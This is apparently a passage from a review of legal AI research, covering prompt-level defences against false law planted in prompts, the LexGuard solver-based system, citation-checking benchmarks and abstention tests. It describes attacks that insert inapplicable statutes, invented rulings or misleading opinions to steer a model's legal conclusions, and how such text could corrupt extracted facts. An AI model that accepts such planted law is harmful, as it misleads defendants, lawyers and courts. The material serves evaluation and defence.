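The easiest defence against false law is to change the prompt, which needs no new training and works with any model. Hu and colleagues tried three changes in J&H. The first added the provision closest to the facts, the second told the model to reason step by step through the four elements, and the third showed it typical cases of the crime and of a similar crime.

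The published results leave out GPT-3.5 and cover only the attack that adds another offence's elements to the facts, so it is unknown whether the remedies work against a wrong statute or charge name. The table shows the performance drop ratio in per cent when the added elements came from the other offence's statute.

| Model | No remedy | Closest statute | Step by step | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
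| Baichuan2 | 31.27 | 15.83 | 33.42 | 3.17 |
| ChatGLM3 | 12.26 | 5.40 | 10.71 | 6.22 |
| LLaMA3 | 36.67 | 12.59 | 33.72 | 33.06 |
| Farui | 12.13 | 11.49 | 15.14 | 27.29 |

Adding a statute helped every model and halved the average drop, from 23.1% to 11.3%. Step-by-step reasoning left the average almost unchanged, at 23.2%. Worked examples almost eliminated Baichuan2's drop but more than doubled Farui's. Hu and colleagues suggest that models focus too much on the details of the example cases, which could explain Farui's result but not Baichuan2's.

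The table gives the drops in accuracy but not the accuracies themselves, so the drops are hard to interpret. If the examples had confused Baichuan2 into guessing among the four options, its accuracy would be about 25% with or without the attack, and its drop would be close to zero. The examples may also have revealed part of the answer. If they showed the correct crime and one similar crime, they narrowed the four options to two. A user who doesn't know the correct charge couldn't choose such examples.

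The added statute enters the prompt in the same way as J&H's inapplicable one, so it helps only if the search finds the right provision. For the factory fire, the closest provision could easily be the arson article. In *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o with articles that a search system had retrieved from the Chinese code. For provisions that define offences, the model's precision fell from 67% to 59% and its recall stayed at 73%. With the search, the model therefore found no more of the applicable statutes and named more inapplicable ones.

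Better prompts do little for a newer model either. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a detailed reasoning guide telling it to match each fact to an element and rule out similar statutes. In a test where changes to the facts should change the applicable law, its overall score rose only from 72.4% to 73.4%. Worked examples raised it to 73.6%.

The effect of examples also depends heavily on the task. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate rules and facts into a program that computes the answer. Worked examples raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 18.5% to 90.8% on hard questions about airline baggage fees, but lowered it from 44.4% to 15.2% on hard income tax questions. This may be because baggage calculations resemble one another, while tax cases differ in ways that make an example misleading.

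### What legal training protects against

Farui, the only legal model in J&H, lost less accuracy than the other models when given a wrong statute or a wrong charge name. With the wrong name, it lost 10.72% of its accuracy, while the others lost between 15.96% and 26.98%. Its answers also depended less on which statute was in the prompt. Farui was right in 88.8% of cases with the correct statute and 82.4% with the statute for a similar charge, so the choice of statute must have determined at least 6.4% of its answers, compared with at least 36.3% for LLaMA3.

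One would expect this of a model that already knows the law. But Farui had no such advantage when the attack added elements of another offence, and a judge's opinion misled it badly. Hu and colleagues also didn't test the model that Farui was built on, so Farui's better results may come partly from its size or general ability.

Legal training does not make up for an old base model. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that specialised models built on older ones score well below most recent general models at predicting articles and charges. In the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly updated 51% of the affected provisions when new facts changed the applicable law, compared with 23% for the legal model DISC-LawLLM and 0% for LexiLaw. A model like LexiLaw could look very stable under attack because it does not respond to changes in its input.

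It is also unclear whether legal training teaches a model to use a correct statute. In the same tests, giving the models the right statutes raised DISC-LawLLM's average sentencing error from 32 to 46 months and LexiLaw's from 24 to 29. The researchers' 2026 paper reports that the right statutes lowered both models' errors on one of its two datasets, using a measure that gives large errors more weight. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) suggests that legal training helps a model spot errors in the citations it is given, but not supply the right citation itself.

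Developers could train models more directly to avoid superfluous statutes. *JPO* rewards a model for the articles it names by multiplying precision by recall. For the factory fire, naming only Article 134 would earn 1 × 1 = 1, while adding the arson article would halve the precision and earn 0.5. But this reward would train a model to disregard a misleading arson article only if the training prompts contained such articles.

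### How LexGuard uses a solver

LexGuard, Chen and colleagues' own system, uses an SMT solver called Z3 rather than leaving the decision about a statute to a language model. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, an SMT solver determines whether any values of the variables could make a logical formula true. For example, "the weight is under 10 grams" and "the weight is 12 grams" cannot both be true, so a solver would report the combination as unsatisfiable.

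The first stage happens before any case arrives. A language model translates statutes and judicial interpretations into rules of the form

ArticleGuard ∧ ClauseGuard ⇒ Penalty

where ∧ means "and". The article guard contains the general conditions, such as who can commit the offence, what conduct it covers and what interest it protects. The clause guard adds the required mental state, harm and causation, any thresholds such as an amount of money, and the absence of exceptions. Chen and colleagues then check that the rules are well formed, look for contradictory or overly broad ones, and test whether known cases trigger the right rules.

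A prosecution agent and a defence agent, both language models, read the same case description. Each extracts facts, links them to passages in the description and proposes statutes. They also debate which of several similar statutes fits. The system looks up the rules for the proposed statutes, matches the facts to the conditions, and passes the facts and conditions to Z3, which rejects any statute whose conditions are not met. If the facts or proposals conflict, Z3 identifies the conflicting items and the system goes back to the description. Another language model then writes the judgment from the remaining statutes.

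In the factory case, arson would pass the article guard, because a worker can commit it and the fire endangered public security, but it would fail the clause guard, which requires intent. Article 134 would pass both guards.

The negligent version of the fire offence, in the second paragraph of Article 115, would be harder to exclude because a careless worker meets its conditions too. LexGuard ranks one clause above another if the first clause's conditions imply the second's but not the reverse. That rule doesn't work here, because Article 134 also covers accidents without a fire, so meeting its conditions doesn't imply a negligent fire. The published formula also compares only clauses of the same article. LexGuard's other priority rules would have to settle the choice.

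If the extracted facts are right, the design should resist several kinds of false law. The facts will not meet the conditions of an inapplicable statute, an invented interpretation will not be in the rule base, and an altered penalty in the prompt will not change the stored one. However, the rule base must be up to date, and for older conduct it would need dated versions, similar to the date filter for German statutes.

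### Two grams of methamphetamine

The paper's worked example is a real drug case from Nanchang. In August 2019, a buyer sent a man 1,000 yuan through WeChat, and the man delivered 2 grams of methamphetamine that afternoon. Both agents proposed Article 347 on drug trafficking. The facts easily matched its conditions, since the man had intentionally sold narcotics.

The solver then went through the sentencing rules for Article 347, starting with the most severe:

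| Condition | Sentence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Large quantity or severe circumstances | 15 years, life or death | No |
| 10 to 50 grams of methamphetamine | At least 7 years | No |
| Small quantity with serious circumstances | 3 to 7 years | No |
| Small quantity without such circumstances | Up to 3 years | Yes |

Z3 also accepted Articles 64, 65 and 67. Article 64 covers confiscation, Article 65 calls for a heavier sentence for repeat offenders, and Article 67, on surrender and confession, allows a lighter one. LexGuard gave a sentence of two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan. According to the 2025 paper, which used the same case, the court had imposed one year and two months in prison and a fine of 11,000 yuan.

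The solver correctly excluded the severe ranges, where an error would have added years to the defendant's sentence. But it only set a maximum of three years and listed one reason to increase the sentence and one to reduce it. Nothing in its output specifies two years, so that figure seems to come from the language model.

### Does the solver improve accuracy?

On the LeCaRDv2 cases, LexGuard named fewer inapplicable statutes than GPT-5.2 did on its own. For provisions that define offences, its precision was 81.0%, against 70.7% for GPT-5.2, but it missed more of the applicable ones, with recall of 77.1% against 81.1%. Its F1 score was 79.0%, against 75.5% for GPT-5.2. On the second collection, LEEC, LexGuard's F1 score was 78.1% and GPT-5.2's was 76.5%. LexGuard's typical sentencing error was also smaller, at 12.7 months against 14.5 on LeCaRDv2 and 23.0 against 28.5 on LEEC.

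The lower recall on LeCaRDv2 is expected with this design, because a solver can reject a statute but cannot add one that neither agent proposed.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives percentages for the provisions that define offences.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LexGuard | 81.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
| Without the defence agent | 74.2 | 65.5 | 69.6 |
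| Without the debate | 74.3 | 61.8 | 67.5 |
| Without the solver | 66.7 | 56.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 65.5 | 75.0 | 69.9 |

Without the solver, the agents did much worse than the plain model, so splitting the work between a prosecutor and a defence lawyer isn't enough to improve the answer, and may make it worse.

The table doesn't prove that the logical check itself produces the gain. A filter can only remove statutes, so removing the filter should raise recall or leave it unchanged, but recall fell by 21 points without the solver. The solver must contribute in some other way, perhaps by sending the agents back to the text when their facts conflict.

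The size of LexGuard's gain over GPT-5.2 alone is also uncertain. It is about 9 points in this table but about 3.5 in the main comparison on the same dataset, because GPT-5.2's F1 is 69.9% in the first and 75.5% in the second, while LexGuard's is almost identical in both.

### Choosing between confusing statutes

Another test gave each system a group of similar statutes and asked which, if any, applied. The results below are for cases where at least one statute applied. A single answer can both miss a statute and include a wrong one.

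| System | Exactly right | Missed a statute | Chose a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexGuard | 88.71% | 9.68% | 1.61% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 58.57% | 39.39% | 6.39% |
| With reasoning steps | 55.75% | 42.20% | 6.39% |
| With worked examples | 62.53% | 35.29% | 7.54% |

Most of LexGuard's large lead comes from finding statutes that the plain model missed. A misleading arson article would cause a model to choose a wrong statute, but GPT-5.2 already made that error fairly rarely when nobody was trying to mislead it. Worked examples made the model name more statutes, both right and wrong.

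The systems also seem to have faced different numbers of cases. LexGuard's percentages correspond to 55, 6 and 1 out of 62, while the plain model's fit 229, 154 and 25 out of 391. With only 62 cases, LexGuard's true rate of correct answers could plausibly be from 78% to 94%. Even the low end is far above the plain model's 58.57%, but the comparison is fair only if the two sets of cases were equally hard.

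A breakdown by group gives more reason to doubt the headline figure. It lists the 11 groups in which LexGuard made mistakes, each with three or four cases. LexGuard made 27 omissions and one wrong choice in these groups, but the overall percentages imply six omissions for every wrong choice, which is inconsistent with those counts whatever the total number of cases.

One group, on safety accidents, consists of Articles 133 and 135 but leaves out Article 134, which covers the factory worker. LexGuard missed the applicable statute in all four cases. Some of the other groups would hardly confuse a lawyer. For example, the group labelled "drug storage" contains Articles 363 and 364, which are about obscene material.

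Running time and cost are not serious obstacles. LexGuard averaged about ten language model calls, 107 seconds and 8 US cents per case.

### Valid logic from wrong facts

Chen and colleagues claim that LexGuard's judgments are based on the solver's checks rather than generated directly by a language model. But the solver works only from facts that language models extracted, so if those facts are wrong, it can reach a wrong conclusion even when its logic is correct.

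This appears to have happened in the drug case. The description given to the agents mentions administrative detentions, compulsory drug treatment, an arrest and a confession. Both agents reported earlier convictions and a voluntary surrender, neither of which the description mentions. Z3 then "verified" that the man was a repeat offender who had turned himself in. Administrative detention is not a criminal sentence, so the description does not support the heavier punishment under Article 65. Article 67 is less of a problem because it also covers a truthful confession after arrest.

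The defence agent should have disputed the convictions, but its published prompt for choosing statutes tells it to support the prosecution's position, presumably by mistake. Another prompt tells a language model to pick the most reasonable default when the case lacks information. A missing fact should prevent a statute from applying, but this instruction lets the model fill the gap. In the drug case, the data that reached the solver included a previous prison term.

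Such an error could easily occur in recording the factory worker's mental state, because he probably poured on purpose and the field for intent doesn't specify whether he intended to pour or to start a fire. If a judge's opinion in the prompt led both agents to record "intentional", Z3 would confirm arson.

Two agents give limited protection if they make the same mistake. In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models extract facts from contracts twice and accepted an answer only if both attempts led to it. With one DeepSeek model, 252 wrong answers still got through. A further check of the facts against the source blocked 63 of them (25%), along with 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, the check blocked 14 correct answers and only 8 of 128 wrong ones. The checker is also a language model and can misread the text in the same way.

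A small error in the facts can cause a much larger error in the result. In a tax example from *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a small model copied receipts of $29,314 as $29,114. The solver followed the rules correctly, but the result was off by $1,956.

Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time they tried to write the rules and facts as a program. Wrong facts accounted for 42% to 52% of the errors in tax calculations, while over 93% of the errors in housing law came from applying the wrong rule. LexGuard reduces the risk of applying the wrong rule by translating its statutes in advance and testing them, but it still has to extract new facts for every case.

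Solvers can still be useful. On 240 legal questions that required several linked steps, Li and colleagues found that a solver raised accuracy from 84.6% to 98.8%. But models that tended to repeat the same extraction errors did worse with the full system than with ordinary prompting. The benefit therefore depends on how well the model extracts the facts, and misleading text can also cause errors at that step.

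LexGuard's prompt-injection test did not establish how well the system resists such text. A more informative experiment would record the facts LexGuard extracts with and without the false law. If adding the false law changed the worker's recorded mental state from negligent to intentional, the attack would have succeeded before the solver started.

### Rules that are hard to turn into conditions

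Some legal words have no precise boundary. Courts had to decide, for instance, that locking a victim in a room counts as violence in a robbery. A formal rule can require violence, but applying it still takes a judgment about whether an act like this qualifies, and in LexGuard a language model makes that judgment. Even the rules for Article 347 depend on whether the circumstances are "serious".

A rule base can also lack a concept. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a tax system with no adequate vocabulary for itemised deductions. The system consistently overestimated the tax in cases involving them, although the source text described the deductions clearly.

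Formal logic is also stricter than ordinary legal reading. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements. In 71 of them, the original annotators had accepted a statement as following from the contract, but it did not strictly follow without an unstated assumption. Two annotators using the strict definitions still disagreed on 19% of the labels.

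The same researchers had five models translate the clauses into logic for the Z3 solver. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the solver than by answering directly, at 74.5% compared with 63.1%. The other four scored 6 to 23 points lower with it. Since the answer key followed strict logic, which should have favoured a solver, the lower scores probably came from faulty translations. In one example, the clause only required the parties to return materials on request, but the model added permissions and continuing obligations.

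Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard covers only statutes, not case law or deliberately vague rules. This is a serious gap in countries where precedent determines what a statute means. Missouri's law against camping on state land could pass every formal check even though the state's Supreme Court has struck it down. LexGuard also cannot check whether a precedent in a lawyer's brief is real or supports the argument.

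Wang and colleagues propose a more modest use of solvers. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the result and show them to a lawyer, rather than give a verdict. For the factory fire, it could report that arson applies only if the worker knew the belt would catch fire and accepted it. A lawyer could then look in the file for evidence of this, which a judge's unexplained opinion would not provide.

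## Checking citations and declining to answer

LexGuard's solver compares a statute's conditions with the facts of a case. Most citation checks start with something simpler, which is whether the cited authority exists. A full check asks four questions, which roughly match Taranukhin and Shwartz's criteria for legal warrant, and each one requires different information:

| Question | What the checker needs | Input in the factory case that fails |
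|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | A complete catalogue of statutes and cases | An invented ruling that classes every factory fire as arson |
| Is it in force? | Dates, amendments and later decisions | An outdated version of Article 134 |
| Does it say what the writer claims? | The official text | Article 134 with a basic maximum of five years instead of three |
| Does it apply here? | The text and the facts of the case | Article 115 on arson, quoted accurately |

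The questions get harder further down the table, from looking up a citation, which takes seconds, to deciding whether a provision applies, which is a large part of what lawyers do.

Proposed court rules focus on whether citations are real and accurate, which is easier to check than whether they apply to the case. According to Demir, the State Bar of California wants lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A lawyer could satisfy either rule, as described, by accurately quoting a real provision that has nothing to do with the case.

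### Real provisions that do not support the claim

Checking only that a cited provision exists misses most bad citations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models that had no search tools. For 350 of the questions, another model classified every numbered provision cited in the answers. Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that does not exist. Checking that each provision exists would have caught about 80 of some 2,400 bad citations, or 3.4%.

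One of the hardest questions was which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator. The answer is Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022, but the models mostly gave approximate citations. If a model cites a neighbouring article instead, checking only that the article exists in a database won't catch the error.

The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also classified the citations, so its own score deserves some caution. However, a legal team checked a sample and agreed with it in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a bad citation. In every disagreement, GPT-5.4 had missed bad citations that the team found, so the true share of bad citations is probably higher than 46.8%.

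### Errors planted in real briefs

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tests whether AI can find bad citations in a document. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson took 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They also added 300 model-written statements of what a case had decided, 258 of which were wrong.

In the main test, each model worked as an agent that listed the citations, quotations and legal claims in an excerpt, then looked them up in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, or on the web. The agent kept a record of what it had verified and could take up to 30 steps. The table shows the percentage of each kind of error that three of the models found.

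| Planted error | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong case name | *Boone v. Vinson* with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Wrong page | 511 instead of 514 | 52.8 | 18.9 | 50.9 |
| Misquotation | "resides within" instead of "falls within" | 95.2 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
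| Misstated holding | A power under a local statute attributed to the Eighth Amendment | 83.2 | 60.3 | 48.9 |

The perfect scores for non-existent citations overstate how well the models detect invented cases, because the researchers used series of law reports that do not exist. An invented case cited to a real series would be harder to spot.

A checker should be judged on its false alarms as well as the errors it finds, because one that flagged everything would find every error. For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 with tools found 84 but raised about 122 false alarms. Without tools, it found 58 and raised about 100. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 63 and raised 20.

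About a quarter of the citations in this collection contained an error. In most real documents a smaller share would be wrong, so false alarms would be a bigger problem. In the comparison of eight ChatGPT generations that Demir cites, also by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 cited a non-existent case or attached the wrong name to a real reference in 6.6% of its citations. If errors were that rare and the systems flagged sound citations as often as they did in the test, only about one in eight of GPT-5's warnings would be right, and about two in five of Claude Code's.

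Many false alarms come from gaps in the database, so treating every citation it lacks as invented would mean accusing many honest lawyers. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini flagged 87 of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case.

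CourtListener also lacks page numbers for many opinions, which helps explain why the models missed so many wrong page numbers. More seriously, it does not show whether a precedent is still good law, so an agent that relies on it cannot tell. None of the five planted errors tested this.

About 37% of GPT-5's misses occurred because it ran out of steps, even though the typical excerpt had only two citations. Full briefs would be harder still, since the longest in the collection had more than 1,000 citations.

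### Checking a claim against the full opinion

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of the cited opinion, so the models did not have to search for it. The models had to decide whether the opinion supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The 3,396 claims concern 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court and imitate the short notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

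A language model wrote the true claims and then made false versions of them in seven ways:

| How the claim became false | Correct label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Contradicted | 97% |
| Reversing the outcome | Contradicted | 96% |
| Swapping a name or statute for another one in the opinion | Contradicted | 91% |
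| Attributing the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | Contradicted | 86% |
| Adding a plausible detail that the opinion omits | Not found | 81% |
| Stating that the court declined to address an argument that the opinion never mentions | Not found | 80% |
| Adding a relevant precedent that the opinion never cites | Not found | 72% |

The models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims with no support in the opinion. The rate for these unsupported claims ranged from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. Gemini may have had an advantage, since it extracted the sample claims from real briefs and seems to have written the test claims too.

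Some of these mistakes are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion never uses those words, but it cites the section of New York's traffic law that defines that offence. Most of the models accepted the claim. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the models relied on their own knowledge of the law, but few lawyers would object. Relying on that knowledge is more dangerous when it is wrong or when the court decided something unusual.

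Even a perfect checker of this kind needs the right text. If someone had altered the opinion, the checker would approve claims that matched the alteration.

For all but eight claims, at least one of the seven models was right, so Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models. But in the Colombian study, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may be because Manrique and colleagues tested memory, and models that learned from similar material share the same gaps. Mistakes in reading a supplied text probably vary more from model to model.

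### When none of the options is right

When a search returns only authorities that do not fit, the model should decline to choose one, which is difficult for models. Two of the Colombian questions that all 15 models missed had "both" or "none" as the correct answer.

Demir tested this with the 5,314 test questions of CaseHOLD, a larger collection of multiple-choice questions from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, but hides the court's description of that case's holding (the legal point it decided). The model must choose the correct description from five options; the other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 questions replaced the correct holding with a different real holding.

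In one of these questions, the court refused to create a remedy that looked better for the appellant only in hindsight. All six generative models chose a holding about claims and remedies that a party had pursued too late, which sounds relevant but came from a different case.

The study also included four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. For example, a decision model might give "none of these" 55%, one holding 30% and the other holdings a combined 15%. TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and trains it so that its probabilities match how often it is right.

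The table gives percentages. The last two columns come from the version with the sixth option.

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| d1-ultra | 84.9 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 |
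| *Generative models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 7.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

A model choosing at random among the six options would wrongly pick a holding 83.3% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than chance on these questions. Accuracy on the original questions is a poor guide to how often a model makes this mistake. Gemini and pplx-decider were almost equally accurate on the original questions, but pplx-decider picked a holding much more often when none was right.

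Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the questions that had a correct answer. Gemini was better at telling these questions from those without one. It recognised 62.2% of the missing holdings, close to Jev's 69.9%, and made less than a sixth as many false abstentions.

A decision model has the advantage that its user can adjust how cautious it is, for instance by treating the answer as "none" whenever that option's probability exceeds 20%. By default, pplx-decider recognised that the holding was missing in 43.5% of the cases where it was. This rose to 57.7% when Demir set the threshold to allow the same rate of false abstentions as Gemini (4.2%).

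A generative model can also give a confidence figure with its answer, but that figure may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In a smaller test, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% when it chose wrongly. Making it abstain when its stated confidence was below 90% helped, but finding a suitable threshold requires questions with known answers.

Most of the six generative models are small and cheap, and those with adjustable reasoning ran at a low setting. Larger models might abstain more reliably.

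### The price of a second opinion

Demir also combined the two kinds of model. The "agreement gate" accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one, and otherwise sends the question to a person for review. On 3,720 of the questions, this reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, where the correct holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share of correct results fell slightly, from 78.5% to 78.0%.

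Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir scores each policy as

cost = *k* × *W* + *R*

where *W* is the percentage of wrong citations, *R* is the percentage of unnecessary reviews and *k* is the cost of a wrong citation relative to a review. The gate costs less than Gemini alone when

9.4*k* + 12.7 < 18.4*k* + 3.0

which is true when *k* is above about 1.08. The gate is therefore worthwhile as soon as a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review.

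A person who reviewed every question and made no mistakes would set the upper limit. About 68.6% of the questions have a correct holding among the options, so *R* would be 68.6 and *W* would be zero.

| Policy | Cost at *k* = 1 | Cost at *k* = 5 | Cost at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini with the gate | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| A person reviews everything | 68.6 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

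Reviewing everything is cheaper than using the gate when *k* is above about 5.9. This is consistent with Demir's own results, in which, at *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less.

Demir knows of no measurement of *k* in legal research. It is surely well above 6 for a court filing, because looking up a case takes minutes and a wrong citation can bring a fine or damage the client's case. A lawyer would therefore still have to check every citation. The gate is more useful for early research that someone will check later.

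The formula also understates the work. If the gate flags a question that has no correct holding, the formula counts the result as correct and adds no work for it, but a person still has to look at the question.

In the 9.4% of wrong citations that remain, both models chose the same wrong holding, which means that pplx-decider repeated about half of Gemini's wrong citations. Shared errors therefore limit the gate, as they limited the majority vote in Colombia. But the gate sends disagreements to a person instead of letting the majority overrule a model that may be right.

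Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a single workstation, to imitate Jev's probabilities for law firms that cannot send client material to an outside service. Before this training, the model picked a wrong holding in 21.8% of the questions without a correct one, a lower rate than any model in the table. But it answered "none" to 58.1% of the questions that did have a correct holding. After training, the first figure rose to 31.2% and the second fell to 24.6%, close to Jev's figures.

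### Telling a model not to guess

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to ask it to. In one test, *LegalCiteBench* required three open models to name, from memory, the cases that a real court had cited. The models answered 9,798 questions twice, once with an extra instruction not to guess if they were uncertain about a citation. The test measured the share of poor answers that still cited a specific case.

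With the instruction, this share fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral-7B. The instruction did not make the citations more accurate, and at most 0.1% of any model's answers were correct with or without it.

The models almost never knew the answer, so abstaining was nearly always the right choice, and the instruction could suppress very few correct answers. On CaseHOLD, where models are usually right, the same instruction might make them decline many questions they would have answered correctly. The test also does not show whether the instruction would help a model reject false law in its prompt, because none of the prompts contained false law.

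### Which checks would catch an inapplicable statute?

Suppose a model concludes that the factory worker committed arson and cites Article 115. Most of these checks would let the citation through:

| Check | Would it reject the arson article? |
|---|---|
| Looking up the article | No, because it exists |
| Checking dates and later decisions | No, because it is in force |
| Comparing the quotation with the official text | No, because the quotation is accurate |
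| Checking a claim against the article | No, if the claim is only that the article punishes arson |
| Offering "none of these" | Possibly |
| Comparing each condition with the facts | Yes, if the checker has the right facts |

A seemingly relevant test in *LegalCiteBench* replaces the correct case with a real but wrong one. In one question, the text describes a Utah ruling on a dead man's estate, and the model must decide whether the user can cite a Kansas case about a hospital authority for the same point. But the question includes the name of the Utah case, so a model can spot the mismatch without knowing any law. Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models, had the highest score. The scoring is also generous. If correct and incorrect citations were equally common, a model that approved everything would score about 60 out of 100, and the lowest-scoring model got 67.

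Demir's test is closer to the arson problem because every wrong option is a real holding that does not fit the passage. Even the most cautious of the ten models picked a wrong holding in 30.1% of the questions without a correct answer. Models could do worse with the arson article if a user or search system presented it as relevant, since nothing in Demir's questions recommended a particular holding.

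The most direct check is to compare the article's conditions with the facts, as LexGuard does. Demir and Canbaz's method could be adapted for this by using the case file as the source and "the worker intended to cause a fire" as the claim. If the file describes the worker as careless, models usually detect the contradiction. They are worse at detecting that evidence is missing, as when the file does not mention his state of mind.

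An agreement gate could also help if the second model saw only the facts. The arson article could mislead both models in the same way if both read it, but if only one did, a disagreement would suggest that the article had influenced the answer. None of these studies tried this, and the gate would also flag answers that a correct statute had improved. In J&H, the correct statute raised LLaMA3's accuracy by 15.5 points, so it must have changed at least 15.5% of the model's answers, and the gate would have flagged all of those improvements for review.
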